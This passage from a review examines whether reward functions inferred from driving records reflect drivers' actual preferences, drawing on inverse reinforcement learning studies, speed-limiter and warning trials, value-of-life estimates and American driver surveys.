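Huang and colleagues use the weights to explain individual decisions. One driver stayed in lane although moving left would have been faster, which they attribute to the driver's large weight on sideways comfort. But they inferred that weight from the driver's behaviour, so the explanation is partly circular. The driver might instead not have noticed the gap. The researchers acknowledge that their model cannot handle irrational decisions.

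The feature for speed lost by other drivers raises the same doubt as Schwarting and colleagues' angle, because drivers who avoid making others brake may mainly be worried about being hit from behind. Removing the feature increased the error on the left-out clips from 1.816 to 1.899 metres. Huang and colleagues conclude that courtesy matters, but the difference is only about eight centimetres.

### Calm and aggressive drivers in one reward

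A general reward can badly misrepresent drivers who differ a lot. Suppose a calm driver takes a gap of a certain size in the next lane 5% of the time, and an aggressive driver takes it 95% of the time. In Ziebart and colleagues' formula, their preferences are equally strong, at 2.944 units, but opposite. An analyst who pools equal numbers of clips from the two will see half the gaps taken and infer that the drivers have no preference. A car with this reward would take gaps at random, which neither driver does.

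When one reward is fitted to clips from many drivers, differences between drivers look like inconsistency in a single driver. Collecting more clips would not help unless the analyst also knew which driver each clip came from. Drone recordings show each car for a few seconds, which is often too little to distinguish a difference between drivers from inconsistency in one.

Choosing clips by manoeuvre creates another bias. If the two drivers meet suitable gaps equally often, the aggressive driver makes 95 of every 100 lane changes. A single reward fitted only to lane changes will then describe almost only the aggressive driver, although half of the drivers are calm.

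### The validation on highD

In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) tested whether a model maximizing a reward fitted to a driver would drive like that driver. They copied the reward from one of the first controllers designed to let an automated car anticipate how people will react to it. The controller's inventors had demonstrated it only in simplified simulations.

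Siebinga and colleagues found 5,581 suitable lane changes in the highD motorway recordings, all single moves to the left, and fitted a separate reward to each one. Each reward had four features, which covered keeping to a desired speed, staying in the middle of a lane, staying on the road and keeping away from other vehicles. They then simulated a driver with each reward, starting from the human driver's position on the same road.

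The result was checked at two levels, which psychologists call tactical and operational. The tactical level is the choice of manoeuvre, such as changing lanes or staying behind the car in front. The operational level is how the driver carries out the manoeuvre, including the margins left to other vehicles. The two were checked separately because a single measure of distance can make a crash look like a small error. A simulated car that hits a vehicle in the next lane may be only a metre or two from where the real driver went.

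The fitting failed for 2,302 of the lane changes, or 41%. The researchers had no record of how fast each driver wanted to go, so they used the car's highest recorded speed. In almost all failed cases, the fitting appeared to be moving towards rewarding drivers for not travelling at their desired speed. This suggests that a driver's top speed over a few seconds is a poor measure of the speed they want.

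The other 3,279 rewards produced the following manoeuvres. Every real driver had changed lanes.

| What the simulated driver did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lanes | 1,318 | 40.2% |
| Hit another vehicle | 875 | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the car in front | 593 | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

Only 40% of the simulated drivers chose the right manoeuvre. With failed fits included, the method reproduced fewer than a quarter of the original lane changes. The conditions were favourable, because each simulated driver was placed in the same situation from which its reward was inferred and was given the exact future path of every nearby vehicle.

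Simulated drivers who changed lanes left less room than real drivers did. At the moment of crossing, real drivers were on average 1.05 seconds behind the vehicle in front, and simulated drivers 0.85 seconds. The difference was larger for time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit the vehicle ahead if neither changed speed. The averages correspond to about 5.3 seconds for real drivers and 2.1 seconds for simulated ones. Simulated drivers who stayed in lane mostly tailgated, while people who follow another car tend to drift back and forth around a preferred gap.

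Siebinga and colleagues trace many of the crashes to the feature for keeping away from other vehicles. It penalises closeness in a fixed area around each vehicle, whether or not the two are on course to collide. A real driver who moves into a busy left lane enters this area, usually quite safely. The fit can account for the move only by giving the feature a low weight, as if the driver cared little about collisions. The simulated driver with this low weight then has no reason to change lanes, because the left lane still carries a penalty, so it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle ahead.

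In these cases a driver changed lanes to avoid a slower vehicle, but the inferred reward implied that the driver was indifferent to hitting it. The researchers point out that more examples from the same driver would probably not have helped much, because the fault was in the feature, not the weights. They suggest replacing the feature with time to collision.

The result does not show that reward inference always fails this badly. The simulated drivers planned only a fifth of a second ahead, too short a time to account for the benefit of joining a slow lane now to pass a lorry later. Huang and colleagues used a five-second planning horizon and many clips per driver, and ruled out crashes from the start. Their rewards performed much better, but their tests covered only the driver's final position and broad choices of lane and speed, not the margins left to other vehicles. Siebinga and colleagues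 also criticise Schwarting and colleagues' test of merging because it measured average squared errors, which are a poor guide to whether the predicted manoeuvres were realistic.

### Fits from 2025 and 2026

In *TreeIRL*, Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) used an inferred reward in a real car. Their employer, Motional, tested the system over more than 500 miles of automated driving around Las Vegas.

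The system searches through possible sequences of actions and keeps promising, safe paths. A neural network then scores each path for how human it looks, and the car follows the one with the highest score. The researchers trained this network on 1,360 hours of expert human driving. In each training example, they treated the candidate closest to the expert's path as correct and adjusted the network to make it more probable. They gave errors in speed five times the weight, to match the experts' speeds more closely.

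Tomov and colleagues report that their planner had the best overall balance of safety, progress, comfort and human-likeness among those they compared. This is probably largely because the search mainly handles safety and progress, leaving the inferred reward to choose between, say, slowing gradually and slowing abruptly. This seems a sensible use of driving records, since most people presumably prefer a smooth stop. However, the inferred reward has no separate weights for speed, comfort or anything else, so one cannot tell from it how much the experts valued each. If they usually drove slightly over the limit, the network could learn that this looks human.

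Song (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving*, used named features to study cut-ins, in which a driver moves into a tight gap and may force the car behind to brake. Song selected moments in the highD recordings when a driver was alongside a gap of 1 to 4.5 seconds and travelling at a somewhat different speed from the car behind the gap. The models then predicted whether the driver would move in within three seconds. The features described how feasible, safe, comfortable and efficient the move would be, and the larger models used more detailed versions of them.

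The theory treats a cut-in as a game between two players who sometimes choose the worse action, as in the Boltzmann model. The first driver cuts in or stays, and the second yields or carries on. But in three of the four models, Song assumes that cutting in is worth the same to the first driver whether or not the second yields. The second driver's response then doesn't affect the calculation, so these models describe an ordinary choice by one person.

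The weights are also hard to interpret. In the simplest model, the weights on safety when cutting in and on comfort and efficiency when staying were all 2.000, the highest value the software allowed. Song reads them as measures of drivers' priorities, but because all three reached the limit, they suggest only that drivers care about all three, not which matters most. The fitting also gave extra importance to cut-ins because they are rare, so the model predicts them more often than they happen.

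The most accurate model was right 76.4% of the time, compared with 78.5% for a model that always predicted "stay". Song reasonably argues that catching a rare and dangerous event means giving up some accuracy. The model caught 24% of cut-ins, and 51% of its cut-in predictions were correct. Another version caught 49% of cut-ins, but with more false alarms.

Song also reports 11 times the precision of an earlier game-theoretic model, but the figures for that model look wrong. It supposedly caught 39% of cut-ins, with only 4.4% of its cut-in predictions correct. Since cut-ins make up 21.5% of cases in this dataset, it would have had to predict about 190 cut-ins in every 100 cases.

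### A driving game with a known score

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) changed the decision model instead of the features. People look ahead a limited distance, and further in some situations than in others, but standard methods assume that they take all future rewards into account.

Their method fits one reward for each person along with several simulated planners, which look different distances ahead and use rough estimates for anything later. A second stage finds the mix of planners that best matches what the person does in each situation. Barnes and colleagues had already found in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2024) that a ten-step horizon predicts routes at least as well as an unlimited one, but they used the same horizon everywhere.

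One of the tests uses a computer game that 47 people had played for an earlier study. Each player drove along a three-lane road among 35 slower cars until they crashed, ran out of fuel or overtook everyone. The score is known exactly. Every fifth of a second, a player earned

0.2 × (speed / 10)²

points, lost 200 points for a collision, and received a bonus for overtaking every car. This makes the game a rare opportunity to check an inferred reward, because the researchers know what the players were supposed to be pursuing.

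The game also shows why foresight matters when interpreting crashes, which happened in 72% of games. A player travelling at 60 units per second earns 36 points a second. A player who crashes at that speed with 30 seconds of fuel left loses 200 points at once, plus up to 1,080 points they could have earned by driving on. A player who looks only 4.8 seconds ahead, the longest horizon in the study, would count just 173 of those 1,080 points. An analyst who assumed full foresight could easily conclude that this player did not much mind crashing.

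Allowing foresight to vary raised the share of correctly predicted actions from 62.9% to 71.8%. But the players did nothing in 79.4% of the test moments, so always predicting "do nothing" would have been more accurate. Plain imitation, which infers no reward, also reached 79.4%. Over whole games, however, simulated players using the inferred rewards matched the real players' crash rates more closely than the imitators did, with an average gap of 17 percentage points instead of 26. Part of this closer match may come from a fixed collision penalty that the researchers added to the inferred reward during training.

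Kim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between the rewards from their method and those from the standard one. Reassuringly, the reward does not depend too heavily on the assumed foresight. But two methods that use the same records and similar assumptions may share the same errors. Because the score is known, a stricter test is to check whether the inferred reward rises with the square of speed and falls by 200 points for a collision.

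Some indirect evidence suggests that the inferred rewards at least partly reflect players' goals. Both methods inferred that players were less averse to accelerating than their actions suggested, which makes sense in a game that rewards speed. In a second game, 52 people crossed roads on foot and earned points for moving forward. The inferred rewards favoured moving forward over waiting in all ten types of situation the researchers examined, although players waited more often in six of them. In those six, the inference distinguished the players' goal from their most common action.

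Even a perfect match with the score would be limited evidence about ordinary driving, because the players knew the rules and saw their points. Nobody gives real drivers a formula for weighing time saved against the risk of a fine.

### Traffic law and the choice of features

The main studies differ a good deal in method, but none has a separate term for obeying the law.

| Study | Records | What the reward could contain | Main test |
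|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | NGSIM | Speed, comfort, risk, effect on others | Final position, choice of lane and speed |
| Siebinga and colleagues | highD | Desired speed, lane position, road edges, closeness to others | Same manoeuvre, similar margins |
| Tomov and colleagues | 1,360 hours of expert driving | A single score for human-likeness | Simulation and road driving |
| Song | highD | Feasibility, safety, comfort, efficiency | Predicting cut-ins |
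| Kim and colleagues | Two computer games | A neural network's score for each action | Predicting actions, outcomes of whole games |

If a reward function has a term for speed but none for the speed limit, fitting it attributes every trip over the limit to a liking for speed, and every trip within it to a weaker liking. The fitted weight therefore mixes drivers' liking for speed with their regard for the limit. It may predict well on the recorded road, where the limit is always the same, but poorly once the limit changes.

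The earlier driver, who does 36 mph on 80% of trips along a 30 mph road, might gain 2.772 units of reward from the minute saved and lose 1.386 from breaking the limit. A fit that leaves out the limit recovers only the difference, and assigns a value of 1.386 to the minute. If the council then raises the limit to 40, 36 mph is legal and the driver will do it on 94% of trips, but the fitted reward still predicts 80%. On a road beside a school, where the driver minds speeding twice as much, he will speed on 50% of trips for the same saving. The fitted reward also predicts 80% there, so a car using it would speed past the school more often than the driver does.

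Researchers sometimes conflate what drivers do with what they want before fitting a model. Siebinga and colleagues took each car's top recorded speed as its desired speed, partly because the data do not always give the legal limit. A driver who briefly reached 36 in a 30 zone would therefore be treated as wanting to do 36, and as falling short of that wish whenever they kept to the limit.

Siebinga and colleagues left out every move to the right. German drivers have to return to the right-hand lane when it is free, and they mostly do, but the four features give them no reason to. Leaving these moves out was sound for testing the model, and the researchers explain the decision openly. However, the fitted rewards therefore describe drivers who move left to pass others and have no reason to move back. An automated car with such a reward would need the keep-right rule from another source.

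Adding a feature for legality would help only if the records cover the same kinds of driver on similar roads with different speed limits. On a single stretch of motorway with one limit, exceeding the limit always means driving fast, so the fit may not separate the weight on legality from the weight on speed. If heavy traffic keeps everyone below the limit, the feature never changes and the records can't determine its weight.

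Even then, the new weight would show how strongly the rule affects someone's driving, not whether they support it.

### Comparing weights with what drivers say they want

Researchers could test whether the reward weights are preferences by asking the drivers. The motorway studies could not do this because NGSIM and highD do not identify drivers. Tomov and colleagues used expert drivers, whose preferences may differ from those of the people who will ride in the car.

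Kim and colleagues come closest, since their players also filled in questionnaires. In the driving game, players who described themselves as more impulsive made larger changes in how far ahead they looked when another car was close. The correlation was 0.29, or 0.42 after allowing for differences in score. In the walking game the correlation had the opposite sign. The researchers point out that people generally looked further ahead near cars in the driving game and less far ahead in the walking game, so in both games impulsive players showed the usual response more strongly. This explanation is plausible, but repeated fits gave rather different results for the same driver.

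The questionnaires measured impulsivity, anxiety and similar traits. A correlation with impulsivity may support the model's account of how people plan, but it cannot confirm that the inferred reward describes what they wanted from the game.

Studies that put instruments in drivers' own cars could allow a more direct comparison, because researchers know who is driving and can ask questions afterwards. They might fit a reward to a few months of someone's trips, work out how many minutes it implies the driver would give up to stay within the speed limit, and then ask the driver the same question. Agreement would be encouraging, especially across many drivers. Disagreement would be harder to interpret, because it could come from habit, a misjudged time saving or an answer meant to make the driver look good.

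## Experiments that separate preference from habit and misjudgement

When a driving record fits several explanations, researchers can change one thing and see whether drivers behave differently. They can give drivers information, remind them of the speed limit, or make breaking it more expensive. Suppose a car starts showing its driver the speed and the limit, and a driver who used to do 36 mph in a 30 zone slows to 30. The driver could still have done 36, so they probably had no settled preference for that speed.

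Each change should affect some drivers and not others.

| Change | Who should slow down | Who should carry on at 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Show the speed and the limit | Drivers who missed the sign or misjudged their speed; habitual drivers, if the display interrupts the habit | Drivers who prefer 36, or who overestimate the time it saves |
| Explain how much time speeding saves | Drivers who overestimated the saving | Most others |
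| Charge for speeding | Anyone who notices the charge and thinks 36 is not worth it | Drivers who think it is worth it, or forget the charge |

A driver's response to a charge is harder to interpret than a response to a reminder. A driver who slows down to avoid a charge may still prefer to drive at 36 when doing so is free.

### Misjudged time and misjudged speed

Over a distance of D miles, increasing speed from v₁ to v₂ mph saves D/v₁ − D/v₂ hours. On a 10-mile trip, going from 30 to 40 mph saves five minutes, but the same increase from 60 to 70 mph saves only 1 minute 26 seconds.

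Drivers tend to overestimate the time they can save by speeding up from an already high speed, such as from 90 to 130 km/h, and underestimate the saving from a low one, such as from 30 to 45 km/h, according to Stockholm University's *Mental models of driving and speed*. The psychologist Ola Svenson identified this time-saving bias in 1970. In a later study, *Driving speed changes and subjective estimates of time savings*, Svenson asked people to match pairs of speed increases that would save equal amounts of time, and they showed the same bias. They also underestimated how much further a faster car travels before stopping, and grossly underestimated the added risk of a fatal accident.

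Eriksson, Svenson and Eriksson, in *The time-saving bias*, tested whether people make the same mistake while driving. Participants drove a stretch of road in a simulator at a set speed, then drove it again at the speed they thought would save exactly three minutes. On a 10-mile trip, someone who started at 30 mph would need to drive at about 35 mph, and someone who started at 60 mph would need to drive at about 86 mph. The bias persisted and affected the speeds people chose.

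*Speeding and the time-saving bias* (2010) suggests that the bias may help explain why drivers sometimes break the limit. This seems plausible on a motorway, but 30 mph (48 km/h) is closer to the speeds at which people underestimate the time saved by driving faster. A driver who does 36 mph in a 30 mph zone may therefore save more time than they think, and correcting their estimate could encourage them to speed. The earlier driver who expected to save 120 seconds and saved only 60 would be more typical of fast roads.

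The formula also assumes that the car can hold its speed. In *A study on young male drivers' performance and cognitive shifts*, drivers who were trying to save time on roads around a campus sped and changed lanes more often. This shortened their trips where there were no traffic lights, but made little difference where there were. The drivers largely accepted this result when the researchers showed it to them. Another set of recordings would be needed to find out whether they went on to drive more slowly.

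Drivers can also misjudge how fast they are going. *The Effects of External Motivation and Real-Time Automated Feedback on Speeding Behavior* (Reagan, Bliss and colleagues, 2013) describes a 1969 experiment by Schmidt and Tiffin. Participants could tell fairly accurately when they had reached 40 mph from a standstill. But when they had got used to 70 mph and were asked to slow to 40, they slowed only to 50 on average. Someone who has just left a motorway might drive at 36 mph and believe they are doing 30.

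Surrounding traffic also affects how fast drivers think they are going. In *Dynamic measurements of speed and risk perception during driving*, drivers overestimated their speed in bends while overtaking or chasing other cars. They underestimated it on straights when the car in front was pulling away, perhaps because they took the growing gap as a sign that they were going slowly. A glance at the speedometer would correct either mistake, so drivers who speed because they misjudge their speed should respond to a simple warning.

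### Warnings and payments in Michigan

Reagan and colleagues tested warnings and payments on 50 drivers around Kalamazoo, Michigan, over four weeks. During the first week they only recorded how people drove. In either the second or third week, 40 of the drivers had a warning system, which sounded and flashed the speed limit when they went 5 mph or more over it. Half of these 40 could also earn a bonus in both weeks. The other ten drivers had neither warnings nor bonuses. In the fourth week, the researchers removed the warnings and bonuses for everyone.

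Warnings alone had modest effects. Drivers who got warnings but no bonus spent less time 5 mph or more over the limit, but on 35 mph roads they spent more time 1 to 4 mph over it, too little to set off the warning. The share of time they spent at or below the limit did not change reliably.

Since the display flashed the limit, drivers who kept speeding after a warning almost certainly knew it. The result therefore suggests that most of these drivers' speeding came from preference, habit or misjudging the benefits and risks. But Reagan and colleagues had deliberately recruited habitual speeders, who lived and worked in the area and probably knew most of the limits already. Ignorance of the limit may explain much more of the speeding among occasional speeders or on unfamiliar roads.

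The bonus reduced speeding more than the warning did. Each driver started the week with $25 and lost 3 cents for every six seconds spent 5 to 8 mph over the limit, or 6 cents for every six seconds spent 9 mph or more over. The share of time at or below the limit rose from 68.9% in the first week to 83.1% and 81.9% in the two bonus weeks, then fell to 71.0% in the fourth week. Adding the warning to the bonus made little difference.

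Drivers who could earn the bonus cut their time over the limit by more than 40%, which shows that they could control their speed when they had a reason to. But they may still have wanted to speed when there was no bonus to lose. On a 3-mile road with a 30 mph limit, driving at 36 mph takes five minutes instead of six, and would have cost a driver $1.50 of the bonus. That is equivalent to paying $90 per hour saved, which many people who like driving at 36 mph would refuse to do.

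The speeding that remained is not a good measure of preference either, because the first 4 mph over the limit cost nothing. Some drivers also said they treated the bonus as a game and tried to win, so it may have affected them more than an ordinary charge of the same size.

A warning also tells drivers that someone is checking their speed, which could itself make them slow down. The cars in this trial recorded speed every week, including the first, although the researchers did not initially say that speeding was their main interest. If learning of that interest had been enough to change people's driving, the drivers without a bonus should have slowed down even in the week without warnings. They did not reliably do so, though a group of 20 is too small to rule out a slight effect.

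Warnings seem to have worked better in Scandinavia. Reagan and colleagues cite a large Swedish trial in which speeding fell by 10 to 20 percentage points while the systems were active, with a smaller reduction later on. In a Danish trial, drivers who received only warnings sped less than drivers who received only a financial incentive, the reverse of the Michigan result. Reagan and colleagues suggest that Danish and Swedish drivers may view speed limits more favourably. If so, the warnings worked by reminding drivers of a standard they already held. But the Danish cars had no display showing drivers how much of their bonus was left, which may have made the money less effective.

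The effect of a warning can also fade over the course of a drive. *Evaluating longitudinal speed control dynamics approaching work zones* tested different warnings before roadworks. Further along the road, in an 80 km/h zone, about 75% of recorded speeds were over the limit in all three groups, and the researchers concluded that the effect of the first warning had largely worn off. A driver who slows for a warning and then speeds up again may have returned to a preferred speed or may have stopped paying attention.

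Speed cameras charge drivers for speeding outside an experiment, and drivers respond to them in different ways. *Drivers' behavior confronting fixed and point-to-point speed enforcement camera* used tracking data from taxis in Iran's Fars province to sort drivers into law-abiding drivers, consistent speeders and "kangaroo" drivers, who slow down for the camera. Consistent speeders might accept the fine or might not have noticed the camera. Some may also have braked briefly between readings, because the trackers recorded speed only every ten seconds, in which time a car at 90 km/h covers 250 metres.

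### A limiter that drivers could override

The British trials of intelligent speed assistance, which the researchers called intelligent speed adaptation, show deliberate speeding more clearly. Lai, Chorlton and Carsten (2007), in *Overall Field Trial Results*, analysed 79 drivers from Leeds and Leicestershire who each used a car fitted with the system, which was off for the first 28 days, on for the next 112 and off for the last 28.

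When the system was on, it took the speed limit from a digital map, reduced engine power at that speed and braked gently if necessary. Drivers could override it by pressing a red button on the steering wheel or pushing the accelerator to the floor. It came back on when they slowed below the limit, entered a different speed zone or pressed another button.

The table shows how much of the distance in each period people drove over the speed limit, and how much they drove with the limiter overridden. It leaves out 20 mph roads, where they drove very little.

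| Speed limit | Over the limit, before | Over the limit, system on | Over the limit, after | System overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 39.5% | 35.0% | 39.0% | 8.1% |
| 40 mph | 28.4% | 23.9% | 28.5% | 7.7% |
| 50 mph | 27.8% | 24.1% | 28.7% | 7.0% |
| 60 mph | 6.8% | 5.7% | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| 70 mph | 31.3% | 24.5% | 33.0% | 16.3% |

The reduction on 30 mph roads looks small for a device meant to prevent speeding. Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues (2008), in *Executive Summary of Project Results*, explain that the system reacted with a lag, so cars could go somewhat over the limit downhill or briefly after entering a lower limit. Most of the remaining speeding on these roads therefore happened with the limiter still engaged, and it was mostly slight. The speed that drivers stayed below for 85% of the distance fell from 34.7 to 32.2 mph.

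Overriding the limiter is better evidence of preference than speeding in an ordinary car. The display showed the limit, and the driver had to do something specific to exceed it. This largely rules out a missed sign or a moment's inattention.

The override figures also give a rough estimate of how much speeding was deliberate. On 30 mph roads, the overridden distance was about a fifth of the distance drivers had previously covered over the limit (8.1 out of 39.5). On 70 mph roads, it was about half (16.3 out of 31.3).

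A fifth is probably too low for the 30 mph roads, because a driver who wanted to do 32 could often do so without overriding the system. Before the system came on, people drove about 15% of the distance at more than 34.7 mph, and the overridden distance is roughly half of that. A reasonable guess is that drivers would choose to do between a fifth and a half of the speeding on these roads even knowing the limit.

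Neither figure is a firm bound on preference. Some drivers may have preferred to speed, but not enough to keep pressing a button. Others may have overridden the limiter because someone was tailgating them, or because they misjudged the risk. Participants felt less safe with the system when overtaking or in fast traffic, and might override it then without liking speed in general.

Drivers also overrode the system more often as they gained experience with it. They may have become tired of driving at the limit, which would suggest a preference that the system's novelty had hidden at first. But overriding may itself have become a habit, with drivers pressing the pedal to the floor at the same point on the same road each morning. One test would be whether they still did it there when they had plenty of time and no one was behind them.

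Before the trial, the researchers asked drivers how strongly they intended to speed and split them into two groups at the median. The group with stronger intentions overrode the system more on 70 mph roads, but the two groups behaved similarly on 30 mph roads. Overriding on 70 mph roads therefore seems to reflect what drivers wanted to do, while overriding on 30 mph roads may depend more on traffic, habit or the circumstances of the trip.

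*Would those who need ISA use it* examined a speed limiter that drivers could turn on when they liked, which they did for about half of their driving time. Drivers who said they enjoyed exceeding the limit used it less, as one would expect if they preferred to speed. But on real roads drivers were also more inclined to keep up with the traffic around them, so leaving the limiter off does not always reflect a driver's own preference.

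Volunteers may not be typical drivers. The British researchers wanted people who drove over 10,000 miles a year, and excluded anyone with a conviction for an offence such as drink-driving or more than two accidents in the previous three years. Drivers willing to spend months with a speed limiter may also have objected to it less than most people would. For both reasons, the general population might override the limiter more often.

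### Why the speeding came back

When the researchers switched the limiter off, speeding returned to about its original level on every type of road. If drivers had been speeding only out of habit, four months with the limiter might have given them a new habit, so the return could be a sign of preference.

However, the limiter may have been a poor way to teach the habit of driving at 30. Lai and colleagues observed that many drivers used the speedometer to keep to the limit when the system was off, but relied on feedback from the throttle when it was on. The engine stopped responding at about the limit, and the pedal vibrated if drivers pressed much harder. In effect, these drivers had practised pressing the pedal until the car stopped accelerating, and in an ordinary car the same habit leads to speeding.

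The trial also measured intentions, using the theory of planned behaviour. In this theory, people act on their intentions, which depend on their attitudes, the approval they expect from others and how much control they think they have. Intention explained only 11% of the variation in speeding between drivers. The other 89% includes differences in roads, traffic and how well the questionnaire measured intention, so it cannot all be habit.

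People's recorded speeding was more closely related to how often they had sped in the past than to their intentions. Researchers sometimes treat past behaviour as a sign of habit, but someone who has always preferred to drive at 36 would also have done so often. Others therefore ask people directly whether they do something automatically or without thinking. These questions measure habit more directly, though it is hard for people to report accurately on what they do without noticing.

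Two other factors were even more closely related to recorded speeding. Drivers sped less if they believed that speeding made an accident more likely, or if they felt a stronger moral obligation not to speed. Some of what looks like a preference for speed may therefore depend on a belief about risk. Drivers' own standards also seem to partly affect how they drive.

Drivers had a weaker intention to speed at the end of the trial than at the start. After using the limiter, they were also less likely to believe that speeding would get them to their destination sooner. They reported fewer violations on the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire, and the number continued to fall after the limiter was gone. Their recorded speeding had nevertheless returned to its old level.

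This is evidence against misjudged time as the main explanation, since the belief changed without a change in driving. It fits habit well, because habitual drivers could sincerely intend to slow down and still fail. But after months of questions about speeding, people may also have given the answers the researchers seemed to want. Drivers had also become more likely to say that speeding would make them feel good, which gives some of them a reason to speed other than saving time.

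A more direct test would be to help people act on an intention they already have. Psychologists use if-then plans for this, such as "if I pass a 30 sign, then I will check my speedometer". If such a plan reduces speeding among drivers who already want to obey the limit, habit or forgetfulness probably caused some of their earlier speeding. Making a plan could also increase motivation, so researchers could ask drivers to plan for one kind of road and measure their speed on other kinds too. A reduction only on the roads in the plan would suggest that it had interrupted a habit, while a reduction everywhere would suggest that the drivers had become more motivated to obey the limit.

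### Switching off speed assistance in new cars

Rzeczpospolita's *Elektroniczny stróż prędkości. Żeby ratował życie, musi zdobyć zaufanie* (2026) reports that the European Union has generally required speed assistance in all new cars since July 2024. Some manufacturers limit acceleration or make the accelerator pedal harder to press, while others only provide warnings. Drivers can turn the system off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car.

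This could become a large natural experiment. A driver who leaves the system on might like it or might never have thought about it, just as the employees in Beshears and colleagues' examples mostly kept the default pension arrangement. Switching the system off is an active choice that a driver who objects to it has to repeat on every trip. But pressing the button could soon become a habit, like putting on a seat belt.

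So far, the evidence from ordinary owners is more about whether they switch off safety technology than about how fast they drive. The headline of Carscoops' *One In Five Drivers Switches Off The Safety Tech* (2026) refers to safety technology in general, so the share who turn off speed assistance could be higher or lower. An analyst would also need to know why drivers turn it off.

Many drivers probably switch speed assistance off because it is annoying or inaccurate. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for speed assistance, reports a study led by Oliver Carsten in which drivers rated audible warnings and a vibrating pedal as annoying and preferred a system that controlled the speed directly. If they mainly disliked being kept to the limit, one would expect them to prefer the warnings.

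Speed limit warning systems also make mistakes. In tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, the MG ZS showed the wrong limit one time in four (Hyde, 2026, *Speed limit warning fail*). Awan (2026), in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, reports that the same research found a gap in how British and European regulators assess these systems. A driver may reasonably turn off a system that keeps beeping when the car is within the limit. To treat switching it off as evidence of a preference for speeding, researchers would at least have to compare owners of accurate and inaccurate systems.

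### The value of a life inferred from speed limits

Economists have used changes in the law to infer how people weigh time against safety. In 1987, the US federal government let states raise the speed limit on rural interstates from 55 to 65 mph. Ashenfelter and Greenstone, in *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, compared the time drivers saved with the additional deaths.

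Raising the limit from 55 to 65 mph helps to separate a liking for speed from regard for the limit, because the roads stayed the same. Ashenfelter and Greenstone found that drivers went about 2.5 mph faster, or roughly 4%, which implies that they had averaged a little over 60 mph when the limit was 55. Drivers evidently neither kept strictly to the limit nor ignored it, since their speed rose by only a quarter as much as the limit did. States may also have changed how strictly they enforced the limit, so respect for the rule may not explain the whole increase.

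The value of a statistical life is the total that people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. If 10,000 people would each pay $150 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, the value is $1.5 million.

In the 21 states that raised the speed limit and had complete data, drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death. At the average hourly wage, about $12.30 in 1997 dollars, this time was worth $1.54 million. The states chose the higher limit, so they presumably valued the time saved at least as much as the lives lost. The $1.54 million is therefore an upper bound on how much they valued a life, with a sampling error of perhaps a third. Ashenfelter and Greenstone also used differences between states to estimate the value itself. Most of these estimates were below the upper bound, but they were very imprecise.

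The bound reflects a preference only if the people who chose the new limit knew roughly how much time it would save and how many people would die. Svenson's findings suggest they may not have known. The new limit applied at high speeds, where people overestimate the time saved, and people grossly underestimated the increase in fatal accidents for every speed increase he tested. If legislators, or the voters they answered to, expected twice the real time saving and half the real number of deaths, they would have thought the change saved 500,000 hours per death, and that this time was worth about $6.2 million. They could then have valued a life at $5 million, more than three times the supposed upper bound, and still supported the change.

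The study cannot show what share of individual speeding reflects preference, because it analyses a state's decision about the speed limit. A driver who does 65 arrives sooner but imposes part of the risk on passengers and other road users. Even a fully informed driver might therefore choose a speed that implies a lower value of life than the one they would want the law to use.

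## What drivers and passengers approve of

A driver may choose a speed on an empty road and still want the law to hold everyone to a lower one. A recording shows at best the speed the driver chose, so researchers have to ask what drivers want the law to require. They have surveyed drivers about dangers and rules, let people ride as passengers in simulated cars, and trained raters to score alternative manoeuvres. People in these studies answer different questions, and someone who approves of a rule in a survey may not want a car that follows it.

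### What American drivers say and do

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, surveys drivers every year. *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index* (Zhang and Steinbach, 2026) reports the answers of 2,699 licensed drivers who had driven in the previous 30 days. The survey company recruited its panel by random sampling rather than by asking for volunteers, and most percentages have a margin of error of about two points.

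The last column of the table is calculated from the published totals. If 91% of drivers think something is very dangerous and 38% have done it, the two groups add up to 129%, so at least 29% of drivers must belong to both.

| Behaviour | Very or extremely dangerous | People important to the driver would disapprove | Did it in the past 30 days | Did it and think it very dangerous (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
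| Reading a text or email on a phone | 91% | 94% | 38% | 29% |
| Typing or sending a text or email | 93% | 94% | 28% | 20% |
| Holding a phone to talk | 69% | 85% | 32% | 0% |
| Running a red light when able to stop safely | 78% | 95% | 28% | 6% |
| Changing lanes quickly or following very closely | 90% | 96% | 22% | 12% |
| Driving while struggling to stay awake | 95% | 98% | 20% | 15% |
| 10 mph over the limit on a residential street | 61% | 90% | 37% | 0% |
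| 15 mph over the limit on a freeway | 48% | 83% | 48% | 0% |

At least 29% of drivers had read a message at the wheel in the past month and considered reading on a phone while driving very dangerous. A recording of their driving would be a poor guide to what they think is right, and perhaps also to what they want, since people often look at a phone without really deciding to.

By contrast, many drivers who speed on freeways may not think it very dangerous. About half of the drivers had gone 15 mph over the limit on a freeway, and about half thought this very dangerous, so the two groups may not overlap at all, though the totals cannot show whether they do. Some 13% said they went 15 mph over regularly or fairly often, compared with under 2% for running red lights. More than half of those who ran a red light had done so only once that month, which seems more like haste or a misjudgement than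 a settled preference.

Drivers in the survey also expected the least disapproval for speeding on freeways. Only 41% thought that people important to them would completely disapprove of it, compared with 76% for driving while struggling to stay awake. However, this question measures what drivers believe other people think. A driver could expect disapproval from a cautious parent and disagree with it, or could be wrong about what the parent thinks. Drivers can misjudge one another, as the high violators in Meadows and Stradling's research did when they overestimated how many other drivers speed.

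Drivers' support for laws is closer to their own views. Zhang and Steinbach found that 83% of drivers support a ban on holding a phone to talk while driving, although 32% had talked on a handheld phone while driving in the past month. At least 15% of drivers therefore support banning something they had recently done. This is probably the survey's clearest evidence that people can endorse a standard and fail to meet it.

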